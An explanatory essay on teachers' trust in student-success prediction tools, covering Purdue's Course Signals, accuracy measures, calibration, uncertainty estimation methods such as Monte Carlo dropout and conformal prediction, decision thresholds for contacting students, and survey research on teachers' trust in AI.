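# Teachers' trust in student-success predictions, and what changes when the model's uncertainty is disclosed

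## Student-success predictions and what it means to trust them

A student-success tool is software that predicts from records or activity data whether a student will pass, fail or drop out, and shows the result to staff. Schools and universities often call it an early warning system. The hope is that staff will learn of problems early enough to help. Institutions have steadily adopted these tools over the past decade, mostly to predict results in single courses, according to *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), an evaluation of AI-guided student support. The tools use common methods, such as logistic regression and random forests, to find patterns in past students' records that went with passing or failing, and apply those patterns to current students.

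### From records to a flag

EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) describes a model that the American vendor trained for South Dakota State University, using data on degree-seeking students who entered between August 2010 and August 2018. The model combines several logistic regressions for students at different stages, because the useful records change as students progress. Before a student arrives, high-school grades, class rank and type of admission matter most. Once the student has some credits, the university's own grades matter more, along with the share of attempted credits that the student has earned.

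The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the student will return next autumn or graduate before then. EAB explains that of ten students with a score of 0.7, seven should on average persist. The same prediction can be expressed as a risk score of 0.3, the estimated probability that the student will fail or drop out. The risk score is a calibrated probability if about 30 of every 100 students with that score do leave.

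To act on a risk score, someone has to choose a cut-off above which the tool flags a student. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026), which compares dropout models on Open University data, gives the example of scoring every student in week 4 and passing those above 0.30 to a tutor for contact. A carelessly chosen cut-off can make the flags useless. In a dropout example in *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025), a statistics paper, the default cut-off of 0.5 flagged nearly every student, roughly two and a half times as many as eventually dropped out. One reason was that a student whose score exceeded the cut-off once stayed flagged until the end of term.

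*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser at a public college whose dashboard flags forty students, enough to fill her schedule for the next month. The example is a composite based on fieldwork and student records at a college in Ontario. One flagged student, a nineteen-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college, is managing well. The model flagged her largely because of her postal code, funding and family background. It did not flag an international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language, because past international students completed at high rates. Nobody contacts students who are not on the list, so the adviser learns of him only when he fails to register for the next term. She cannot look up why either student got their score, because the vendor controls the model and the college sees only its output.

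### Course Signals, the early example

Most later tools descend from Course Signals, which Purdue University in Indiana piloted from 2006 to 2008 with nearly 2,000 students. In autumn 2009 the university extended it to more than 11,000 students in introductory courses. Purdue University's *Signals tells students how they're doing even before the test* (2009) describes an algorithm that checked more than 20 data points, including whether a student had opened the readings, done the practice assignments and joined the online discussions. It combined these with quiz and test grades and compared the result with the work of earlier students. *Course Signals*, Michael Feldstein's retrospective on the blog e-Literate, adds that the software measured logins, assignments, grades and discussion posts against the class average because instructors used the online platform so differently. For example,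 a student who never posts online is no cause for concern in a course that holds its discussions in person.

Students saw a red, yellow or green light on the course page from the second week, often before any test. The instructor then sent a message suggesting a help session or extra reading. How often students got these messages depended on the instructor. Matthew Pistilli, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Bethune, writing in 2012 for EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, put the average at 2.3 rounds of messages per course, and at between 4.8 and 6.2 in the courses they counted as successful.

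The same article reported that Purdue had retained 87% of students who took at least one Signals course and 69% of those who took none. In EDUCAUSE's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013), Mike Caulfield disputed the inference that Signals improved retention. A student who leaves halfway through the first year has taken fewer courses of every kind, including Signals courses. Staying enrolled would therefore lead to more Signals courses, rather than the reverse. Alfred Essa of McGraw-Hill reproduced the odd patterns in Purdue's data with a simulation based on that assumption. The objection does not apply to the grade results. In statistics, for instance, 57% of students earned an A or B with Signals, compared with 30% in an earlier run of the course under the same professor. However, other changes between the two runs could account for some of the gap.

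Commercial developers copied Purdue's analytics but mostly left out its carefully tested messages to students. According to e-Literate, Blackboard's first version gave the risk information to instructors and let them decide what to do with it, and many other designers did the same. The effect of a prediction then depends heavily on how the instructor interprets it.

### Who receives the flag

"Teacher" covers several jobs here, and people in those jobs know different things about the same student. A school teacher sees the same pupils several times a week and knows a lot about them that isn't in any log. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of AI in school classrooms, one teacher with 15 years' experience described putting pupils who dislike each other in separate groups. Teachers in that study said they would not fully trust an AI system's decisions.

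A university instructor with three hundred first-year students may not know most of their names, but does know whether the first quiz was too hard. The tool mainly helps this instructor by monitoring the students more closely. Feldstein remarks that any instructor with enough time would look at the same four measures from the online platform. The instructor may also not be allowed to know why a student was flagged. For example, a disability can raise the risk of dropping out, and a risk score could reflect that, but Feldstein notes that instructors in Massachusetts are not allowed to ask about disabilities.

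Tutors at a distance-teaching university may never meet a student and instead rely on marked work and messages. Advisers see results from all of a student's courses but don't sit in on the classes. Sun, Mhaidli and colleagues, in *Taking Student Data for Granted?* (2018), interviewed eight advisers, along with developers and students, about Student Explorer, a University of Michigan tool that marks students red, yellow or green if they are below, level with or above the class average. Some instructors entered grades late or kept them somewhere else, and the display didn't show advisers that anything was missing. A red symbol could therefore mean a failing student or an incomplete gradebook. One adviser used it as an opening for the student to explain what was going on. This fits an earlier study of nine advisers, summarised in eCampusOntario's *General User Perceptions of Learning Analytics*,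 in which most opened the tool with the student in the room, although its designers had meant it for preparing meetings.

### What an accuracy of 93% leaves out

Vendors and researchers usually describe a tool by how often it is right. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) uses an invented case to show the limits of such figures. A warning system predicts whether students will pass a final physics exam, and its developers test it on 1,000 students whose results they already have.

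| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 30 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 80 |
| Predicted to pass | 20 (false negatives) | 900 (true negatives) | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

(The labels depend on what the model predicts. McConvey and colleagues treat success as the positive outcome, so their "false positive" is a struggling student whom the tool misses.)

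Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, here (30 + 900) / 1,000 = 93%. A system that flagged nobody would score higher, at 95%, because it would be right about all 950 students who passed, but it would help no one. When few students fail, accuracy mostly measures how well the tool identifies students who were never at risk of failing.

Sensitivity is the share of failing students whom the tool caught. Here it is 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%. Kieser and his co-authors call this only slightly better than a coin toss, which is a little harsh. Flagging students by coin toss would also catch about half of the failing students, but it would flag about 500 people, while the tool flags 80. Their main complaint is still valid, since 20 students who needed a warning got none.

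Precision, the share of flags that were right, is 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5%, so most flagged students would have passed. This measure comes closest to what a teacher wants to know on receiving a flag. With a lower cut-off, the model would catch some of the 20 it missed but raise more false alarms.

None of the three figures gives the teacher a particular student's chance of failing. Precision is an average over the 80 flagged students, and very different groups can have the same average. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20, and 20 of the flagged students have a risk score of 0.75 while the other 60 have a score of 0.25. If the scores are calibrated, 15 students in each group will fail, so the precision is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, even though no student has a 37.5% risk. A teacher who knows only the precision would treat all 80 alike, though some are three times as likely to fail as others.

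The same goes for students without a flag. Of the 920 whom the system predicted to pass, 20 failed, or about 2.2%. Some of those 20 may have had scores just under the cut-off. Others may have had scores far below it, which would make them unknown unknowns, students for whom the model's prediction is highly confident but wrong. Kieser and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs to know how uncertain each individual prediction is, and that a very uncertain "pass" should prompt a closer look at the student.

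Vendors' figures have the same limit. EAB reports that its South Dakota model scored 0.78 on a standard measure of ranking, against 0.68 for grade average alone. This means that if one student who left and one who stayed are picked at random, the model gives the leaver the higher risk 78% of the time. That is a real gain over grades, but the score describes pairs of students drawn from a whole university. EAB nonetheless tells advisers that they may use the model "with confidence" to assess individual students.

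### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, a distinction that most later research uses. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, in this case what a teacher does with the tool's output. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because time, effort and rules also affect what people do. A tutor who thinks highly of the tool may contact nobody because there are two hundred essays to mark, and an adviser who thinks little of it may work through the whole list because the college requires it.

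Suppose a physics teacher has such a tool for her exam class. In a staff survey, she agrees that it helps her find pupils who need support, which is trust. When the tool flags a pupil, she books that pupil into Thursday's revision session, which is reliance. One flagged boy is heading for a comfortable pass, but he does all his practice from a printed book and leaves no trace on the online platform. If she books him in anyway, she over-relies on the tool, because she follows it when it is wrong. She also over-relies if she notices a pupil's blank homework but does nothing because there is no flag, and the pupil then fails. Under-reliance means rejecting the tool when it is right. For example, she might dismiss the flag on a girl who talks well in lessons but has stopped handing in work, and who then fails.

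If her reliance were calibrated, the teacher would book the girl in and let the boy keep reading, because she knows that the platform holds plenty of evidence about the girl and almost none about the boy. She would follow the tool only where it is likely to be right. Researchers often set a slightly different test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition on which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Experimenters can score this because they know the correct answers, but a teacher in October can't yet know which predictions are correct, and a sensible decision may still turn out badly.

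Following a good tool's every prediction does not count as appropriate reliance under either test. A teacher who followed all 1,000 of the physics predictions would be right 930 times and over-rely 70 times, intervening needlessly with 50 students and leaving alone 20 who then failed. Her trust score would show none of this, which is why Raees and Papangelis want researchers to measure decisions directly. People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts but seldom turned to them, for fear of being judged, and relied heavily on AI answers that they trusted less. The study had only eight participants, all learners rather than teachers, so it shows that trust and reliance can diverge but gives little evidence of how often they do.

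Even where trust does lead people to rely on a tool, more trust helps only if the tool is accurate enough to justify it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked doctors to make a series of 30 diagnoses. For each one, the doctors decided alone, saw the advice of a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, decided again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust out of ten. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. The experimenters did not assign trust levels at random in this part of the study, so something else, such as a doctor's own confidence, may explain part of the pattern. But the pattern is what one would expect if trust makes people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong.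 In the physics example, raising teachers' trust would then get help to more of the 30 students who needed it, but also send more of the other 50 to revision sessions they did not need.

To do better than that, teachers need to know where the tool tends to fail. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) also makes this a condition of calibrated trust. Teachers learn this only slowly from experience because they wait months for the exam, whereas the doctors learned the right answer after every case. Even then, if a teacher helps a flagged student who goes on to pass, she cannot tell whether the flag was wrong or the help worked.

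## Measuring uncertainty about one student, and when it should change a decision

### Two students with the same risk score

Suppose a university's tool gives two first-year students, Leah and Tom, the same risk score of 0.30. Leah has middling marks and attends most of her classes. The tool's training data includes several hundred earlier students with records much like hers, and about 30% of them failed. Which students failed depended mostly on later events, such as illness or luck with the exam questions. Adding another thousand such records would barely change Leah's score.

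Tom transferred from a college that grades differently, and the training data includes only six students like him. The failure rate among such students could be 10% or 50%, and Tom's predicted risk of failing, 0.30, is the average of the two. Records of a few hundred more transfer students would show which rate is right.

Statisticians call Leah's kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, and Tom's kind epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

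A single risk score doesn't show this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, because its possible biases average out. Model confidence doesn't show the difference either, because it is the distance between the risk score and the cut-off, which is the same for Leah and Tom.

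Which uncertainty counts as chance depends on what the university records. If it started recording paid work, night shifts might explain some of the apparent bad luck among students like Leah. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce even the uncertainty that people call irreducible. However, a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

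More data can also fail to remove uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a constructed example in which all the training data comes from one kind of case and the prediction concerns another. More data of the first kind never reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of the second kind removes it. The boy in the physics class who practises from a printed book presents a similar problem. However many years of platform logs the school collects, they can't distinguish a pupil who works on paper from one who does no work, but his teacher could find out by looking at his exercise book.

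### Checking that 0.30 means 30%

To check whether risk scores are calibrated probabilities, researchers group past students by score and compare each group's average score with the share who failed. A graph of these two values is called a calibration curve, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. da Silva and colleagues ran this kind of check on their dropout models. For most models in one of the two families they compared, the gap between predicted and actual withdrawal was between about 0.01 and 0.04, so a score of 0.30 would typically correspond to a withdrawal rate between 26% and 34%.

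The check needs a lot of students. If ten students each have a true risk of 0.30, there is still about a 30% chance that at most one fails or at least five do. A lecturer with one small course therefore can't tell from a single year's results whether the scores are accurate.

Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new setting. Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, studied three theoretical computer science courses at two German universities, with between 104 and 148 students each. They counted students who failed or nearly failed the exam as at risk. They corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's raw scores to the known results. This worked well within a course, especially for methods that combine many decision trees, whose uncorrected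 estimates were often too extreme. It also worked when they applied a model trained on a logic course to another course at the same university.

At the other university, the same model overestimated students' risk even after the correction. In the original logic course, 56% of students had been at risk, compared with 14% in the new one. Adjusting the cut-off to the new course's share of at-risk students improved the flags, but Schwerter and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowing the share in advance.

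Even good calibration only describes groups of students. In the physics example, where 50 of 1,000 students failed, a tool that gave every student a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Leah and Tom can also both belong to a perfectly calibrated group. If half of the students in Tom's position have a true risk of 0.10 and the other half 0.50, then 30% of them fail, which matches their score.

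### Running the same network a hundred times

One way to tell Leah from Tom is to disturb the model slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing When to Defer*, using data from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Their knowledge-tracing models were neural networks that use a student's past answers to predict whether the next answer will be correct. That is a much narrower question than whether a student will leave their studies, but the method can be used with any neural network trained with the dropout technique.

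Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one part. Developers normally switch everything back on before making predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching parts off at random and repeat each prediction many times (100 in the Eedi work). Each run gives a slightly different probability.

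The researchers then average the runs and calculate the entropy of the average, a standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an average probability p of failing, the entropy in bits is

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)].

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain, 0.47 when p is 0.10 and 1 when p is 0.50. Suppose all of Leah's runs give 0.30, while half of Tom's give 0.10 and half give 0.50. Both students average 0.30, so their entropy is the same, 0.88, and the measure can't distinguish between them.

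The spread of the runs distinguishes Leah from Tom: the standard deviation is zero for her and 0.20 for him. We can also calculate the entropy of each run separately and subtract the average from the total entropy. The difference estimates the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. It is zero for Leah and 0.15 bits for Tom, whose separate runs average 0.73 bits.

Mitton and colleagues tested three networks on about 149,000 answers from 1,493 students who were not in the training data. The networks were right about 72% of the time. The researchers then set aside the 20% of predictions that varied most between runs, assuming a teacher would handle those cases. Accuracy on the rest was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than on the full set. The predictions they set aside were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as those they kept.

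The uncertainty estimates help find errors, but only modestly. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 278 would be wrong. The 200 most uncertain predictions would contain 74 to 79 of those errors, compared with about 56 in a random 200. About 200 errors, more than 70% of the total, would remain among the 800 predictions that the method treats as safe. A teacher who reviewed the 200 uncertain cases would find that the network had been right in about 120 of them.

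The method did best on the hardest quarter of questions, where the predictions it set aside were wrong 2.3 to 2.5 times as often as those it kept. It set aside the smallest share of predictions, 16% to 17%, for the weakest students. Mitton and colleagues count this in its favour because the system doesn't hand weak students over to teachers by default. However, they found that the networks tended to predict failure on hard questions with great confidence, and sorting by uncertainty won't bring those predictions to a teacher's attention when they are wrong. They want this tendency investigated before anyone uses the method where such predictions could harm students.

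It is also unclear how much the hundred runs add to the ordinary probability from a single run of the network. Mitton and colleagues compared their method with item response theory, a standard statistical model that predicts answers from a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Setting aside the cases that were ambiguous under this simpler model improved the ranking of predictions only about a fifth as much as their method did. But they did not test the most obvious alternative, rescaling the network's single-run probability and setting aside the cases closest to 0.50. They also used only one dataset and ran no classroom trial, so the results do not show what teachers would do with the predictions.

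### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers can also train several models and compare their predictions for the same student. Equally accurate models can give different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. This happens because many models can fit the same past data about equally well, especially when the data is noisy. *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) argues that educational data is often noisy and found strong predictive multiplicity in it. For students like Tom, one model may give 0.10 and another 0.50. There are so few such students that these differences barely affect either model's overall accuracy.

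The disagreement can be widespread. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a college admissions experiment, using the same inputs and method but slightly different past data. The models performed similarly overall, yet they placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. That figure includes applicants whose placements differed by just one tenth, so the disagreement may be less dramatic than it sounds.

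A stricter test is whether models with nearly the same error rate give a person conflicting yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) applied this test to predictions of violent reoffending, among other cases. It found that at least one such model would flip the prediction for 72.9% of African-American defendants, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. If something similar held for students, a tool's overall accuracy would not show that its predictions were far more arbitrary for some groups than for others. For tools that output risk scores, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) developed ways to calculate how far one person's score can vary across models that perform almost equally well.

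A narrow range gives less reason to believe a score than a wide range gives to doubt it. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Models that learn from the same platform logs will probably all misjudge the boy with the printed book in the same way. Young proves that under some kinds of training, the disagreement between models shrinks to zero while the actual uncertainty stays the same. Under other kinds, the disagreement mostly reflects the random settings at the start of training.

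A teacher needs a measure of uncertainty before the student's result is known. *How Far Can We Trust the Predictions of Learning Analytics Systems?* (Ben Soussia and Boyer, 2023) proposes a "trust index" for each prediction and applies it to a French distance-learning centre. The index is 1 if the prediction matches the student's real result, and otherwise an average of the model's probabilities for the predicted category. It can therefore describe how well a tool did last year, but nobody can calculate it for a student who has yet to sit the exam.

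### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible results, and mathematically guarantees how often the set includes the right one. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies it to automatic essay marking, but the steps are the same for predicting whether a student will pass or fail.

1. The developers keep some past students out of the training data, say 99 of them, and run the finished model on them.
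2. For each of these students they calculate a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the actual result. A student who failed with a risk score of 0.30 gets 0.70.
3. They sort the 99 scores. For a target of 90% they take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new student, they include every result whose score would be 0.65 or less, which here means every result with a probability of at least 0.35.

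A student with a risk score of 0.45 gets the set "pass or fail", because both results are likely enough to include. Leah and Tom both get "pass", because their probability of failing is only 0.30. A conformal set built on a single risk score is therefore the same for both of them, as is the entropy.

The guarantee is that the set will contain the true result with at least 90% probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the past students used to set the threshold and the new student. The probability may be lower for Tom, for transfer students, or for students who will fail. In the physics example, the system that flags nobody would be 95% accurate, which is above the 90% target, but would miss every failure.

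Smaller groups can lose out in the same way. If mature students made up a tenth of the intake, a tool could cover 95% of school leavers and only 45% of mature students and still reach 90% overall. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group if they have enough past students in it, but they can't do this for each individual. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual from finite data without assumptions about that data.

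The guarantee also assumes that new students resemble the past ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease, using prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 80% to 98% of the time for patients from the original dataset, but only 21% to 25% of the time for patients from a different hospital database. The mismatch was a deliberate stress test, but a university that buys a tool trained elsewhere may create a similar one without knowing it. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warnings about subgroups and changed populations for conformal prediction in general.

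### When to contact a student

These measures aren't enough to decide whether to contact a student, because the decision also depends on the resources help takes and how much good it does. Let B be the average benefit of contact to students who would otherwise fail, including those it doesn't rescue, and let k be the resources used to contact one student, in the same units. If a pass is worth 8 units and help rescues half of the students who need it, B is 4. Suppose contact does nothing for a student who would have passed anyway. If a student's probability of failing is p, the expected gain from contact is pB − k, so the teacher should contact the student when p is greater than k/B. If k is 1 and B is 4, the cut-off is 0.25.

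This means that someone should contact both Leah and Tom, although each will probably pass and the conformal set for each contained only "pass". The most likely result is a poor basis for this decision when missing a failure is much worse than having an unnecessary conversation.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis, a way to judge whether a risk model is worth using. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that choosing a cut-off amounts to choosing how many false alarms to accept for each correct one. A cut-off of 0.25 means accepting three, so contacting a student who would have failed brings a net gain of 3 units and contacting one who would have passed loses 1.

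The physics tool from Kieser and colleagues flagged 80 students, of whom 30 failed. Contacting all 80 would gain 30 × 3 − 50 = 40 units. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) recommends comparing such a figure with two policies that need no model, contacting nobody and contacting every student. Here those policies would gain 0 and lose 800 units, so the tool is worth having. If B were only 2, each correct flag would gain 1 unit, and contacting all 80 would lose 20 units, which is worse than contacting nobody.

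The individual risk scores show which students the gain comes from. In the version of the example where 20 of the flagged students had a score of 0.75 and the other 60 had 0.25, all 40 units come from contacting the 20 higher-risk students. Contacting the other 60 breaks even.

All of this depends on calibration. If a tool from another university gives a score of 0.40 to students whose true risk is 0.10, a tutor who follows the rule will contact them and lose an average of 0.6 units each time.

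### What a check is worth

So far, Tom's extra uncertainty has made no difference, because contacting either student gains an expected 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 units. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide at once. It starts to matter when that person can wait or find out more.

Suppose the tutor can ask Tom's old college how its grades compare, and the answer will show whether his risk is 0.10 or 0.50. If it is 0.10, she leaves him alone, which gains nothing but avoids an expected loss of 0.6 units. If it is 0.50, she contacts him and gains 1 unit. The two are equally likely, so she gains 0.5 units on average, compared with 0.2 if she contacts him without asking. The check is therefore worth 0.3 units. If contacting a student takes an hour, she should be willing to spend up to 18 minutes on it.

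The same check on Leah is worth nothing. Her risk would still be 0.30 afterwards, and the tutor would contact her either way.

The size of the uncertainty matters less than whether it extends across the cut-off, as the following cases show.

| Risk score | True risk | Best choice without a check | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
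| 0.30 (Leah) | 0.30 | Contact | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.30 (Tom) | 0.10 or 0.50 | Contact | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 or 0.70 | Contact | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 or 0.35 | Leave alone | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The student with a score of 0.60 needs contact whichever figure is true, so a check would only delay it. The student with a score of 0.20 has no flag, so a tutor who works only from the list of flagged students would never look at that case. This supports Kieser and colleagues' advice to look more closely at a student whose predicted pass is very uncertain.

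Disclosure should therefore mainly change which students a teacher looks into. Ignoring Tom's flag as unreliable would lose the 0.2 units that contact would gain even without a check. If checking is impossible or takes too long, the tutor should treat him exactly like Leah.

But teachers can learn things that are in nobody's records. If a conversation could reveal for certain whether a student was going to fail, it would be worth 0.7 units for Leah and the same for Tom, because the tutor could contact only the 30% who need help and skip the rest. Real conversations reveal much less, but a tutor might well discover Leah's night shifts. The tool's uncertainty estimate shows where its own data is thin, but not how much a particular teacher could find out by asking, so a low uncertainty estimate is no reason to stop paying attention to a student.

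### When a teacher can contact only a few students

The cut-off of 0.25 assumes that the tutor has time for everyone above it. An adviser with forty flags and room for ten meetings has to choose, and if help does every student about the same amount of good, she should start with the highest risk scores. The effective cut-off is then the risk of the last student she can fit in. (If some students at very high risk are beyond the help she can offer, she should rank students by p times B instead.)

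This also changes whom she should check. Suppose twelve students have a well-established risk of 0.60, more than enough to fill her ten places. Tom no longer needs checking, because even at 0.50 he wouldn't get a place. She would do better to check a student with a score of 0.50 who might really be at 0.20 or 0.80, and who stays off the list unless she checks him. There is an even chance that he turns out to be at 0.80. He would then take the place of someone at 0.60, which gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units. Because the chance of that is one half, the check is worth 0.4 units.

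But checks take time away from meetings. If three checks take as long as one meeting, a student with a risk of 0.60 misses help worth an expected 2.4 units, or 0.8 units per check. That is twice what the check is worth, so the adviser should skip it and see the ten students at the top. When time is this short, detailed information about uncertainty is useful only if the adviser can act on it very quickly, such as by checking the gradebook for missing marks.

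The university might also do better to pay for more meetings than for better predictions. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the two mathematically and concludes that when resources are very limited and a model already explains even a small part of the differences in outcomes, reaching more people does far more good than improving the model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) combines similar mathematics with a real-world case study and also finds that prediction is not always the most important part of such a system. Neither paper is about teachers, and the argument for reaching more people assumes that help rarely does harm. If so, a second adviser could do more for the thirty students left on the list than a more exact estimate of the uncertainty in their scores.

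## What teachers' trust in predictions rests on

The calculations for Leah and Tom depend on the tutor believing the risk scores. A real tutor may not, or may believe them for reasons that have little to do with the tool's accuracy. The evidence on those reasons comes mostly from questionnaires and interviews, so it is about trust and only indirectly about reliance.

### Measuring trust with a questionnaire

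In 2022 Nazaretsky, Cukurova and Alexandron published a Hebrew questionnaire on teachers' trust in AI-based educational technology. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues used translations of it to survey 508 school teachers for *What Explains Teachers’ Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?* (2024). Teachers rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the ratings into three scores. Seven statements covered benefits, for example that AI can help a teacher spot off-task students. Nine covered concerns, for example that algorithms don't understand the social and emotional side of teaching. The other nine measured trust, with statements such as "I fully trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom."

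Teachers answered the nine trust statements fairly consistently, so the statements probably measure one attitude. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of statements go together, was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This result doesn't show whether teachers with higher trust scores follow a tool's flags more often.

A high trust score isn't necessarily a good sign either. A teacher who rejects predictions when they are likely to be wrong would have to disagree that she "fully" trusts the technology. She would also be right to agree that algorithms miss social and emotional factors, since most student-success tools work from grades and activity logs, but that answer raises her concern score.

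The statements are also about AI in education generally. Viberg and colleagues collected their answers between November 2022 and June 2023, mostly just after the release of ChatGPT, so some teachers may have been thinking of chatbots rather than risk scores. Other researchers divide trust differently. Depaepe, Van Schoors and colleagues (2025) found four factors, or groups of statements that people answer alike, among 311 trainee teachers. Gatongi's *Instrument Validation for Measuring Teachers’ Practice and Trust in AI-Based Educational Technology* found three among 121 serving teachers. Trust scores from different questionnaires therefore can't be compared directly.

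### What predicted trust in six countries

The average scores in the six-country survey differed considerably.

| Country | Teachers | Trust | Perceived benefits | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41 | 3.69 | 4.02 | 2.91 |
| Israel | 99 | 3.71 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| Japan | 87 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Norway | 102 | 2.98 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| Sweden | 111 | 3.21 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| United States | 68 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 3.66 |

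In every country surveyed, teachers rated the benefits of AI more highly than their trust in it. The differences between countries are harder to interpret because the researchers recruited teachers in different ways. The American teachers all worked in one school district in upstate New York, and the Norwegians in five upper secondary schools. The researchers recruited the Brazilians through social media and mailing lists, which may have attracted people already interested in AI. The survey is still larger and broader than most. Tao, Viberg and colleagues note in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits And Risks Of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* that most research on teachers' views of AI covers a single country or a small sample.

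Perceived benefits and concerns together accounted for 49% of the variation in trust. Among teachers with the same level of concern, each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more trust, while each extra point of concern went with 0.36 points less. Some of this may be circular, because a teacher who likes AI in general will probably give favourable answers on all three scales.

Teachers who felt more knowledgeable and confident about AI in education trusted it more, by 0.16 points for each point of confidence. Teachers who chose more realistic descriptions of AI, such as an algorithm that makes decisions from large amounts of data rather than an autonomous robot, also trusted it more. Neither link remained statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the benefits and concerns teachers associated with AI. Viberg and colleagues conclude that knowledge increases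 trust by changing what teachers expect from AI. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show which came first, and teachers who already like AI may read more about it. Age, gender, level of education and subject made no detectable difference to trust.

Teachers who dislike ambiguous situations trusted AI slightly more. After adjustment for their other characteristics, trust was 0.14 points higher for each additional point of dislike. Perhaps these teachers value a tool that gives definite answers, in which case disclosing uncertainty might disappoint some of the teachers who trust it more. But the link is weak, with a correlation of only 0.07 before adjustment, and the teachers surveyed weren't shown an uncertain prediction.

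### Whether the tool seems accurate

Teachers have few chances to check a tool's accuracy, and what they see can mislead them. If a teacher uses the physics tool described earlier, which is right about 93% of students, it will flag an average of eight in a group of 100. Three of those eight would fail without help and five would pass. The tool will also miss two students who fail. The teacher is most likely to remember the flags, and most of those were wrong. If her help then keeps one or two of the three from failing, even more of the flags will seem wrong. She could easily conclude that the tool is wrong most of the time, even though it makes only seven errors in 100 predictions.

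Teachers therefore have to rely on other sources for much of their impression of accuracy. Kizilcec (2023), in *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators*, argues that trust depends on evidence teachers can easily obtain, such as an endorsement from close colleagues, researchers or a reputable organisation. A colleague's recommendation is much more useful if she has checked what happened to students flagged over a few years than if she only likes the dashboard.

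In *If an Algorithm Is Openly Accessible, and No One Can Understand It*, Howley (2018) interviewed eight instructors, who generally trusted an algorithm's predictions of students' skills without understanding how it worked. *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (Tang and Bosch, 2025) found that students trusted a model more when people had designed its inputs, which also risked leading them to follow it when it was wrong. Teachers might react differently because they know more about what the inputs mean.

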